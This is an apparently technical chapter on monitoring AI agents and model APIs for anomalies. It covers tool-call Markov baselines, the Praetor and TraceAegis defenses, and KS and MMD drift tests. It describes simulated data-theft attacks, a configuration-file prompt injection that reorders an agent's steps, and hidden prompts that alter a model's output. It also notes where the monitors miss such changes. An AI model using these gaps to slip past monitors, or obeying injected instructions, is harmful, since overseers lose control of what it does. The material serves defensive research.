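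Rates for real attacks were much lower. Forrest and colleagues mainly studied sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 test messages to trigger as many kinds of normal behaviour as possible, and the messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the baseline had only about 1,500 entries. One attack, which made sendmail add text to a protected file, had a mismatch rate of 4.1%. Another, which used an old mail alias to overwrite files, had a rate of 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same message to each other, had a rate of 1.8%. An operator who set the threshold low enough to catch the second attack would also have flagged the forwarding loop.

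The experiment gives no false-positive rate. The researchers set no threshold, and they added new normal sequences to the baseline as they found them. They expected the method to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the system calls would be ordinary.

In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion investigated why stide, a later version of the method, seemed to need sequences of at least six calls. Stide stores every sequence of a fixed length and counts a mismatch when a new sequence matches none of the stored ones. Using the original data, they confirmed that one attack caused no mismatches at any length below six.

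They hypothesized that the attack's shortest new sequence was six calls long. They call this a minimal foreign sequence, meaning one that is absent from the baseline although all its shorter parts are present. Suppose an assistant has two routines. In one it opens a customer record, writes a note and saves it. In the other it searches, writes a summary and sends it. If it later opens a record, writes and sends, both transitions are familiar and only the run of three is new, so a baseline of pairs cannot detect it.

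On this explanation, the right length depends on the attack, and six is not special. Tan and Maxion cite another team that found a length of two worked just as well as six on its own data.

Stide also ignores probability, so a run that occurred once in a million calls counts as fully normal. Forrest and colleagues had already suggested using a Markov chain to account for frequencies. In 1999 Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared several models of system calls, from plain lists of known sequences to hidden Markov models, which infer unobserved states behind the calls. They concluded that the simpler methods were probably sufficient for this problem.

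### Counting and smoothing

To build a Markov baseline, the operator first collects normal sessions. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji did this both by deliberately exercising a program's normal functions and by recording its everyday use. For an agent, test tasks make it easier to keep attacks out of the baseline, while everyday sessions better reflect what users ask for.

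Software then counts the transitions. Suppose the assistant has only four tools: *search*, *read*, *write* and *send*. In the baseline, 100 calls to *read* were followed by another call. The next call was *write* 80 times, *read* 15 times, *send* 5 times and *search* never. Dividing each count by 100 gives the *read* row of the transition matrix, which has a row for each current tool and a column for each next tool.

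The zero for *search* is a problem. A probability of zero has an infinite surprisal, so a single search after a read would give the whole session an infinite score, even if the assistant had a good reason for it. Smoothing avoids this by giving unseen transitions a small probability. The simplest form adds one to every count:

p(b | a) = (n_ab + 1) / (n_a + k)

Here n_ab is the number of times tool b followed tool a, n_a is the number of transitions from a, and k is the number of tools. The surprisal is −ln p(b | a), measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

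| Call after *read* | Count | Smoothed probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *write* | 80 | 81/104 = 0.779 | 0.25 |
| *read* | 15 | 16/104 = 0.154 | 1.87 |
| *send* | 5 | 6/104 = 0.058 | 2.85 |
| *search* | 0 | 1/104 = 0.010 | 4.64 |

Add-one smoothing works well here because there are 100 transitions from *read* and only four tools. With 20 tools and the same 100 transitions, the 17 tools that never followed *read* would together receive 17/120 of the probability, or 14%, which is a lot for transitions that were never observed. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 to each count reduces their share to 1.7%.

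Rows with few transitions cause another distortion. Suppose the assistant nearly always stops after *send*, and the baseline has only four transitions from it: three to *search* and one to *read*. With add-one smoothing, a *write* after *send*, which has never happened, has a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 2.08. That is lower than the surprisal of 2.85 for a *send* after *read*, which has happened five times. An operator should therefore check the counts as well as the surprisal when a transition raises an alarm.

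A baseline can include the start and end of a session as if they were tools, so that it can show when a session began with an unusual call or stopped earlier than usual. grcwarlock's *agent-cfi*, an open-source program for comparing tool-call patterns, does this.

### Scoring a session

The score of a session is its mean surprisal, the average over its transitions:

score = −(1/m) Σ ln p(next call | current call)

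Here m is the number of transitions. Suppose the surprisal is 0.16 for *read* after *search* and 0.38 for *send* after *write*. The session *search, read, write, send* then scores (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.38)/3, or 0.26. If the assistant sends straight after reading, the score is (0.16 + 2.85)/2, or about 1.5.

Taking the mean surprisal stops long sessions from scoring high just because they have more transitions, but it dilutes rare events, as averaging embeddings does. A session with 19 transitions that average 0.26 and a single *read* followed by *send* scores only 0.39. Also recording each session's highest surprisal avoids this. As a compromise, Stide counts mismatches within a short stretch, such as the latest 20 sequences, so a burst stands out even in a long record.

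The operator has to set the threshold using sessions that were not counted in the transition matrix. A session in the baseline contributed its own transitions to the matrix, so it scores lower than an equally ordinary new session. The operator might use 800 sessions for counting and hold out 200 to set the threshold. If the alarm fires whenever a new session scores above the second-highest of those 200, the expected false-positive rate is 2/201, or about 1%, as long as the new sessions are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

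This 1% is an average over all the held-out sets the operator might have drawn. For any one set of 200, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.8%. At 2,000 sessions a day, that means between about 2 and 56 false alarms a day. More held-out sessions would narrow the range.

### Have the transitions changed?

The same counts can show whether the agent's behaviour as a whole has changed. Suppose that in April, 100 transitions from *read* lead to 65 writes, 15 reads and 20 sends, compared with 80, 15 and 5 in March. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of the data. In one, March and April share a single transition matrix, and in the other, each month has its own. The statistic is:

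G² = 2 Σ n_ab(s) × ln [ p_ab(s) / p_ab ]

The sum covers every transition in both sets of sessions. For the transition from a to b, n_ab(s) is its count in set s, p_ab(s) is its unsmoothed probability in that set, and p_ab is its probability when both sets are pooled. Transitions with a count of zero add nothing to the sum. A larger G² means that a shared transition matrix fits the two sets less well.

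For the transitions from *read*, G² is 11.2. With enough data and no real change, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra free parameters when we fit separate matrices instead of a shared one. Each row adds k − 1, because its k probabilities must sum to 1, so a full matrix adds k(k − 1). With four tools, that is 3 for one row and 12 for the matrix. The 5% cut-off for 3 degrees of freedom is 7.8, so the change in the *read* row is significant at the 5% level.

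A test of the full matrix could still miss this change. The three unchanged rows would contribute about 3 each by chance, bringing the total to around 20.2, below the cut-off of 21.0 for 12 degrees of freedom. Testing each row separately avoids this dilution, but with four tests the operator should lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0125 to keep the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The *read* row's p-value of 0.011 is just below that threshold.

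With 20 tools there are 380 degrees of freedom, and many of the 400 possible transitions will have counts near zero. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for such sparse data. It also assumes that each call depends only on the one before it, which is rarely true of agents. An agent may read thirty files for a long report in one session, then read one file and send a reply in another. The thirty reads come from a single task, but the formula counts them as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

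A permutation test on G² handles both problems if it shuffles the "March" and "April" labels among whole sessions. Shuffling individual transitions would spread the thirty reads across both months and make an ordinary difference in tasks look like a change in the agent.

The *agent-cfi* program makes a simpler comparison, between runs of the same test tasks before and after a change to an agent's code. It is meant to run automatically whenever a developer proposes a change. It calculates the probability of each transition and reports any that has shifted by more than 0.30. According to the documentation, a shift that large blocks the change, but in the sample settings it triggers only a warning. Because the limit is the same for every sample size, the rise in *send* after *read* from 5% to 20% would go unreported even with thousands of sessions, while a tool with only two recorded transitions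 could exceed the limit by chance. grcwarlock reports no evaluation of how often the program finds real problems.

### Longer runs and new transitions

A first-order Markov baseline estimates each call from only the one before it, so it cannot detect the assistant that opens a customer record, writes and sends. A second-order baseline can, because it uses the previous two calls. Looking back further requires far more data, since 20 tools allow 8,000 sequences of three calls and 160,000 of four. Most of these sequences will never occur, but many legitimate ones will be missing from the baseline only because it has too little data.

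This matters most for the strictest rule, which raises an alarm at any transition or run that the baseline doesn't contain. The rule needs no probabilities or smoothing, and its alarms show the operator which step was new. By default, *agent-cfi* applies the rule to transitions and rejects a code change if, for example, a tool that runs system commands now follows a summarising tool.

An operator can estimate the rule's false alarms before using it. The Good–Turing method, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, relies on the types that occurred exactly once:

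P(next transition is new) ≈ N₁ / N

The share of future transitions that will be new is about N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of different transitions that occurred exactly once in the baseline and N is the total number of transitions. If many transitions have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. Suppose the baseline has 10,000 transitions, 40 of which occurred only once. About 0.4% of future transitions will then be new even if the agent does not change. A session with 20 calls has 20 transitions, counting the one from the start to the first call, so its chance of including at least one new transition is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%. At 2,000 such sessions a day, a rule that flags every session with a new transition would raise around 150 false alarms.

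The 8% estimate depends on new transitions being scattered independently across sessions. They probably cluster, since an unusual task may produce several at once, and the share of sessions with an alarm would then be lower. Counting the baseline sessions that contain a transition found in no other session gives a more direct estimate. If 30 out of 500 do, about 6% of new sessions should raise an alarm. The same calculation works for longer runs, where the share is usually higher because more of them are rare.

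### Praetor

Two recent systems apply the strict rule to agents. The first, Praetor (Dang 2026, *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*), blocks a tool call before it happens if the call does not fit the baseline. It records each call together with up to three calls before it, so *send* after *search, read, write* is a different state from *send* after *search, read, read*. Praetor removes any state with fewer than three recorded onward transitions and permits only the transitions that remain.

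Praetor also checks arguments. A number must fall within the range seen in the baseline, widened by 5%, and a value from a fixed list must have appeared before. For free text, Praetor requires the embedding to be close to the average of earlier ones. The operator can also require exact matches for sensitive arguments such as file paths.

Dang built the main baseline from 400 sessions of a customer-service agent with 15 tools and tested it on 100 others. Praetor wrongly blocked a necessary call in two of the 100, a failure rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7%). About two-thirds of the calls it blocked in these sessions were in rare sequences, and the rest had slightly unfamiliar arguments. When Dang increased the total from 500 to 5,000 sessions, the failure rate fell to 0.2%, as expected if most false alarms came from legitimate sequences that were missing from the smaller baseline.

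Across three structured workflows, simulated attacks succeeded 79% of the time without protection and 2.2% with Praetor. Part of this improvement did not depend on the order of tool calls. In the customer-service workflow, 42% of the blocked multi-step attempts to steal data failed because the agent had never used the final tool, so a plain list of permitted tools would also have stopped them. For a computer-use agent with 45 tools, only 15% failed for that reason. Dang also took the normal sessions from one benchmark and the attacks from another, so differences between the benchmarks may have made some attacks easy to block.

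Dang varied the number of earlier calls that Praetor considers, using attacks that began with three normal steps and then took a harmful one.

| Earlier calls considered | Success rate of these attacks | Normal tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Not reported |
| 2 | 45% | Not reported |
| 3 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | Not reported | 3.2% |
| 5 | Not reported | 7.1% |

Dang concludes that looking at three earlier calls works best for structured workflows. With the current call, that makes four, exactly enough to cover three normal steps followed by a harmful one. The result may therefore depend on how Dang constructed the attacks, just as stide's sequence length of six apparently came from one attack on sendmail. Attacks that begin with more normal steps might need a longer window, which would block more legitimate work.

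Dang attached harmful steps to normal beginnings to generate 1,000 attempts to steal data. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence, and the argument checks stopped all 14. Without the check on free text, the success rate of attacks that tampered with tools rose from 3% to 18.5%.

Praetor works best when the agent's work is repetitive. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner with 32 tools and 12.6% of the time against a research agent with 64, because more varied behaviour produces a more permissive baseline. The baseline also goes out of date quickly. After Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%, and the work was estimated to take almost nine hours.

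### TraceAegis

A strict n-gram baseline would treat an unseen order of tool calls as an anomaly, even when the order doesn't matter. For example, a medical assistant may look up the orthopaedics and psychiatry departments in either order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by grouping tools into levels. Two tools can share a level if past sessions called them in both orders. TraceAegis then splits each session into shorter units, so *record symptoms, find department, orthopaedics, psychiatry* becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.

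TraceAegis flags any session that contains a new unit. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their content makes sense, using conditions it summarised from earlier sessions. It might flag a session in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. This second step goes beyond an n-gram baseline because it reads the arguments and results.

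The researchers simulated a clinic assistant and a purchasing assistant, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions had new sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with inconsistent content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. The clinic figures are consistent with a test set that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions, which would mean TraceAegis flagged about 3% of the normal ones.

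Removing the step that splits sessions into units lowered TraceAegis's clinic score from 0.965 to 0.756, whereas removing the summarised conditions lowered it only to 0.908. The full system found 148 of the 150 clinic sessions with inconsistent content but only 141 of the 150 with new sequences. A plain list of known sequences would have caught every new sequence, so the splitting probably made some of them look familiar.

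Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 sequence anomalies that testers created. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the verification stage. Any change of order stands out in such a rigid workflow, so the result is weak evidence of how well TraceAegis would work on agents that choose their own steps.

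### A four-letter alphabet

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) gives the most detailed transition matrix from everyday agent use. Deng recorded 347 sessions over eight days from one system, which carried out tasks such as programming, web research and writing documents. Each of the 3,015 steps has one of four labels: explore, execute, plan or verify. The labels come mostly from the tool and its context, so reading a new file counts as exploring, while rereading a file the agent has just changed counts as verifying. The agent labels its own planning steps.

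| Current step | Next: execute | Next: plan | Next: verify | Next: explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| Plan | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 56.8% |
| Verify | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 39.1% |
| Explore | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 57.2% |

The agent rarely checked its work directly after doing something, so with this matrix as the baseline, *execute* followed by *verify* has a surprisal of 3.9, ten times that of *execute* followed by *execute*. All 20 sessions with that *execute*-to-*verify* transition were successful, so a surprisal score would penalise the agent for careful work. An agent stuck in a loop of *execute* steps would score only 0.39 per step, less than half the average for transitions from *execute*. To detect the loop, the operator would need a lower threshold as well as an upper one.

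Deng also looked for runs of three actions associated with failure. The only significant one was *plan, explore, plan*. The 42 sessions containing it succeeded 83.3% of the time, 10.4 percentage points less than the other sessions. This is weak evidence, because only 26 of the 347 sessions failed and just seven of those contained the pattern. A simple comparison of the two success rates gives a p-value of about 0.016. Even if Deng had tested only 15 of the 64 possible runs, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. Deng estimates that reliable analysis of runs of three needs about 1,500 sessions.

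The baseline also mixes sessions from before and after Deng switched on a program that interrupted the agent with advice, such as to stop exploring or to verify its work. The program ran for the last 246 sessions, so the matrix reflects both the agent's own habits and its responses to that advice.

Deng then applied a similar alphabet to 2,000 public sessions of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. Successful sessions moved from editing to verifying more often than unsuccessful ones. The paper gives the rates as 54.2% and 28.1% in one place and as 28.1% and 13.5% in another, so the size of the difference is unclear.

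Deng tested whether a Markov baseline could distinguish failures from successes in the original 347 sessions. He calculated each session's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of its mean surprisal, and found no significant difference between failed and successful sessions (p = 0.51). His best anomaly detector, which used summary measurements of each sequence, had an F1 score of only 0.17. The data provide no evidence that this agent's failed sessions had more surprising sequences than its successful ones, although with so few failures, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

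## How do the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and maximum mean discrepancy tests work?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare two sets of observations, such as an agent's March sessions and its April sessions. The KS test needs one number per session, such as its length or cost. MMD needs only a measure of how similar two observations are, so it can also compare texts, embeddings and sequences of tool calls.

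### The widest gap

KS works with cumulative shares. For any value z, F(z) is the share of sessions at or below z. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two months:

D = max |F_March(z) − F_April(z)|

Suppose the office assistant's sessions become longer in April.

| Tool calls | March sessions with this many or fewer | April sessions with this many or fewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 10% | 0.05 |
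| 5 | 75% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 95% | 85% | 0.10 |

Here D is 0.20. For reasonably large samples, the critical gap is:

D_crit = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

α is the cut-off for the p-value, and n and m are the numbers of sessions in the two sets. At a cut-off of 0.05 the first factor is 1.36, and with 200 sessions in each set the second is 0.1. The critical gap is therefore 0.136, and a gap of 0.20 raises an alarm. The formula assumes that no two sessions have the same value. Session lengths often tie, which pushes the false-positive rate below 5%.

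KS uses only the order of the values, so replacing every length with its logarithm would leave D unchanged. This keeps one extreme session from dominating the result, but it also means KS can easily miss changes that affect few sessions. If one session in 20 starts running to 1,000 calls, the average length rises by about 50, but the true gap is only 0.05. KS also doesn't suit tool names, which have no natural order, because numbering the tools from 1 to 5 in a different order could give a different gap.

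### Reducing an embedding to one number

An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so an operator who wants to use KS has to reduce each embedding to a single number. One option is to project the embeddings onto a line, recording only how far each one lies in a chosen direction. The test then misses any shift at right angles to the line. If the operator chooses the direction by looking for the biggest difference between March and April, the test needs data that wasn't used to choose it, because some direction will show a large gap by chance.

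Another option is to record each embedding's distance from the centre of the baseline. This detects texts that drift outward in any direction, but it misses texts that move around the centre at a constant distance.

The operator can also test every coordinate separately, dividing the cut-off by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), as with the rows of the transition matrix. With 384 coordinates, the cut-off for each is 0.05/384, or 0.00013, and the critical gap for two sets of 200 rises only from 0.136 to about 0.22. However, separate tests miss changes in how coordinates combine, just as separate usage rates miss two tools that start appearing in the same session.

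### KS on features of text

The KS test can work better on simple features of a text than on a compressed embedding. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell developers when a provider has changed the language model they rent. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features of each text, including word count, sentiment, variety of vocabulary and how poorly GPT-2, an older model, predicted the text.

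With 22,000 texts per model, the KS distance on the GPT-2 measure was between 0.18 and 0.52 for the four pairs of models, well above the critical gap of 0.013 for samples of that size. None of the five comparisons between two halves of the same model's texts raised an alarm. Word count and the use of long words were among the most reliable features. The use of common verbs did not separate some pairs of models even with the largest samples.

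A provider might switch models while a developer is still collecting texts, leaving the developer with texts from both models. To imitate this, Dima and colleagues compared pairs of sets in which one set had slightly more texts from the newer of two models. The table shows how often the KS test on word count detected the difference.

| Difference in the newer model's share | 11,000 texts per set | 22,000 texts per set |
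|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The failure at 1% follows almost directly from the formula, because changing 1% of the texts can't create a true gap wider than 0.01 for any feature, and the critical gap for 22,000 texts is 0.013.

These percentages are poor estimates of power, though. With independent samples, chance would push some small differences over the threshold and leave some larger ones below it, so the detection rate would rise gradually. The abrupt jumps suggest that the two sets in each pair shared most of their texts. The GPT-2 measure also suggests this, because two sets that differed by 1% had a gap of only 0.003, whereas two independent sets of 22,000 texts from a single model would typically differ by about 0.008. An operator comparing new sessions with old ones would face more noise than these comparisons did.

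Dima and colleagues also reduced each text embedding to one number and applied KS to those numbers. With 11,000 texts per set and a 10% difference in the mixture, this test detected half of the changes, while KS on word count detected all of them. Testing all the features with a Bonferroni correction detected every 4% difference but no 3% difference. This was only slightly less sensitive than testing word count alone, and it did not require knowing in advance that word count would work best. A version of KS that handled three features jointly was slower and less sensitive.

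In their last experiment, they had Llama 3 70B write book reviews and added a hidden instruction to its prompt to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual reviews looked normal, but a KS test comparing the sentiment of 3,000 reviews with the instruction and 3,000 without gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. The average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Replacing "darkest and saddest" with "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. KS detected both changes, but an operator who saw the less positive reviews could easily have misjudged what the second instruction contained. Every review in the altered set was written with the instruction present. If an attacker had reached only 1% of the sessions, KS would probably have missed the change with samples of this size.

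### Average similarity

MMD doesn't require the operator to reduce each observation to one number. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out its theory. A function called a kernel gives the similarity k of any two observations, and MMD² combines three averages:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent observations from March, y and y′ are two from April, and E means the average over all pairs. If the months have the same distribution, two observations from the same month are on average as similar as two from different months, so the terms cancel and MMD² is zero. If the distributions differ, observations from the same month are on average more similar than observations from different months, and MMD² is positive.

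In the simplest case, the observations are single tool calls, and k is 1 for two calls to the same tool and 0 otherwise. Suppose *read*, *write* and *send* make up 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the calls in March, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in April.

| Pair of calls | Probability that both use the same tool |
|---|---|
| Two from March | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 |
| Two from April | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 |
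| One from each | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.43 |

MMD² is 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.06. With this kernel, MMD² always equals the sum of the squared differences in the shares, here 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1².

An operator has samples instead of the true shares, and a sample creates a bias. Every call uses the same tool as itself, so pairing calls with themselves inflates the similarity within each month. The unbiased estimate leaves those pairs out:

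MMD²ᵤ = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(mn)

The first two sums cover only pairs with i ≠ j. If the operator has ten calls from each month, in the shares above, the two within-month averages drop to 44/90 and 28/90, and the estimate is −0.06. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the distance itself can't, because the estimate must average out to zero when nothing has changed. Ten calls per month therefore provide no evidence of a change. With 1,000 calls per month in the same shares, the estimate is 0.059.

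MMD has no fixed critical value like KS's 0.136, because the range of MMD² depends on the kernel and the data. Software usually sets the threshold with a permutation test, using the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If the observations are tool calls, the test should shuffle whole sessions, as in the test on transitions.

The number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the sample size, from about 80,000 for two sets of 200 observations to about 200 million for two sets of 10,000. The software can reuse them for every shuffle. Gretton and colleagues also describe a faster version that uses fewer pairs but needs more data to reach the same power.

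The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between the two months' averages that any function in a class of smooth functions, defined by the kernel, can produce. The function that produces it is called the witness function. The KS statistic is also the largest difference in averages, but over functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-off, so it is the difference at the cut-off that best separates the two sets.

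### What the kernel and bandwidth decide

The kernel determines which changes MMD can detect. Suppose the assistant's sessions switch from *read, check, send* to *read, send, check*. If the kernel counts the tools two sessions share, MMD² is zero, because the old and new sessions use the same three tools. If it counts shared transitions from one tool to the next, the kernel value is 2 for a pair of old sessions, 2 for a pair of new sessions, and 0 for an old session and a new one, so MMD² is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4.

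For embeddings and other lists of numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two observations, and γ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the earlier example, every March session takes five calls and April's sessions take either two or eight, with the same average in both months. With a bandwidth of 3, MMD² is 0.77. With a bandwidth of 30, it is 0.0003, because the similarities between 2, 5 and 8 are all close to 1. A very wide bandwidth in effect makes MMD compare only the averages. A very narrow one also fails with embeddings, because hardly any two texts have the same embedding, so every similarity is close to 0 whether or not the texts come from the same month.

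The usual choice is the median heuristic, which sets γ to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled data, or 3 in this example. But Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that no theory explains when it is a good choice. The heuristic gave the highest power in their simulation with normal distributions and a Gaussian kernel. Much wider bandwidths worked better with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a matching kernel.

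With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test will detect any difference given enough data. With some other kernels, the test misses certain differences no matter how much data it has. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which can't separate distributions with the same mean and variance. The guarantee for the Gaussian kernel assumes unlimited data, so the test may still miss differences in a sample of 200 emails.

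### Many dimensions

Reddi and colleagues showed that MMD can lose power as the number of dimensions grows, because MMD² itself can shrink towards zero. Researchers had often assumed that MMD works well on data with many dimensions, partly because the error in estimating MMD² doesn't grow with their number. Reddi and colleagues compared two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate, then added coordinates in which the distributions were identical. The added coordinates don't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so by that measure the difference stays equally hard to detect, but MMD lost power at every bandwidth they tried. With the median heuristic, MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives an MMD² of about 0.03 with 10 dimensions and 0.001 with 384.

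Some earlier simulations showed little loss of power because they shifted every coordinate by 1, so each extra dimension added evidence. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of these tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored.

The choice between KS and MMD also depends on how a change is spread across the coordinates. Take two sets of 200 embeddings with 384 independent, normally distributed coordinates. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation in a single coordinate, the KS distance in that coordinate is 0.38, well above the corrected critical gap of 0.22. If a shift of the same total length is spread evenly over all 384, each coordinate moves by only 0.05 standard deviations and has a KS distance of 0.02, so separate KS tests will almost certainly miss the change. MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends only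 on the total length of the shift, and a rough calculation suggests it detects the shift more than 90% of the time in both cases. Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so these figures are only a guide.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the two approaches in *Failing Loudly*, using images of handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the images by, for example, adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one class, and checked whether each method detected the change. To their surprise, separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. When they used principal components analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce each image to 32 numbers and had 1,000 altered images to test, KS detected 54% of the changes and MMD 55%.

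The choice of representation made more difference. KS did best on the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise the images, with a detection rate of 70% at 1,000 images. MMD did best on images compressed by an untrained neural network, with a rate of 61%. These results are some reason to run KS on a few meaningful scores instead of hundreds of raw coordinates.

Both methods performed worse when a change affected only some of the images. With 1,000 images, the best KS method detected 84% of changes that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better in such cases.

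They also found a difference that nobody had deliberately introduced. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits are supposed to come from the same distribution, but a KS test on the individual pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### MMD on language-model outputs

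In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues applied MMD to texts from language models. Their best test, which had a median power of 77.4%, uses a simple Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "Sales rose in March" and "Sales fell in March" match in three of four positions. "In March sales rose" has the same meaning as the first sentence but doesn't match it in any position.

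The Hamming kernel misses changes that leave the share of each token at every position the same. If responses change from half "yes yes" and half "no no" to half "yes no" and half "no yes", each position still has equal shares of "yes" and "no", so MMD² is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried two kernels that can in theory detect any difference. One counts every run of tokens that two responses share, which takes much more computation. The other gives 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, and it has little power in small samples because long responses are rarely identical. With 250 texts from each model, the Hamming kernel had the most power and lost the least power as responses grew from 1 to 50 tokens.

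The test can detect changes that have little to do with the task. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B extra training on 1,000 examples of computer code, then had it continue Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

In their audit of commercial services in summer 2024, the researchers accepted either the full-precision model or the 16-bit version as legitimate, so they counted a difference only if a service's texts differed from both. This rule lowers the test's power but avoids blaming a provider for a common and mild form of compression. They used a stricter cut-off of 0.01, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged a service if at least half of the tests found a difference. Each test cost less than a dollar in fees.

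Some of the 11 flagged services differed a lot from the original. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD² of about 0.03 from Meta's original, roughly the same as the distance between the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's responses to a given prompt also looked less varied. But on programming tasks, MMD² accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between services. Two versions can fail the same task in different ways, which gives a large MMD² but no difference in accuracy.

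Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

### Ranking each response against a reference

Responses vary far more between prompts than between two versions of a model, so a good test compares responses to the same prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares just one response per prompt from the service under test with 100 responses to that prompt from a trusted copy of the model.

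The trusted copy scores every response. At each position in a response, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. If the service's response scores higher than 83 of the 100 reference responses, its percentile is 0.83. One percentile is weak evidence, so the researchers use 100 prompts. If the models are the same, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers check this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared deviations over the whole range, whereas KS uses only the largest deviation.

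They compared this method with MMD and KS, giving each test 100 responses from the service. A dishonest provider might use a cheaper model for only some requests, so the table shows each test's power averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%.

| Change to the model | Rank-based test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, compressed to 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, compressed to 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
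| Gemma, compressed to 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama, compressed to 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Gemma, with a hidden prompt to remove its restrictions | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.867 |

The rank-based test was usually best, and none of the tests detected 8-bit compression well. KS was better than MMD at detecting the hidden prompt but did badly on compression. KS used the same scores as the rank-based test but pooled them across prompts, so differences between prompts could hide a small difference between models.

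However, the comparison is not entirely even. Zhu and colleagues also ran the three original models on a different graphics chip, where alarms should be rare. With a cut-off of 0.05, KS raised an alarm in at most 0.4% of trials, the rank-based test in 6% to 9%, and MMD in 8% to 14%. KS probably raised too few alarms because both sets of responses came from the same prompts, which made them more alike than the independent samples its formula assumes. Some of MMD's apparent power may come from extra false alarms, unless the new chip changed the responses slightly.

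A test of a commercial service exposed a weakness in the Hamming kernel. MMD raised an alarm in every trial of Mistral on Hugging Face's service, while the rank-based test raised one in 19% of trials. The service was omitting the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position and eliminated most of the matches. When the researchers restored the space, MMD raised an alarm in 21% of trials.

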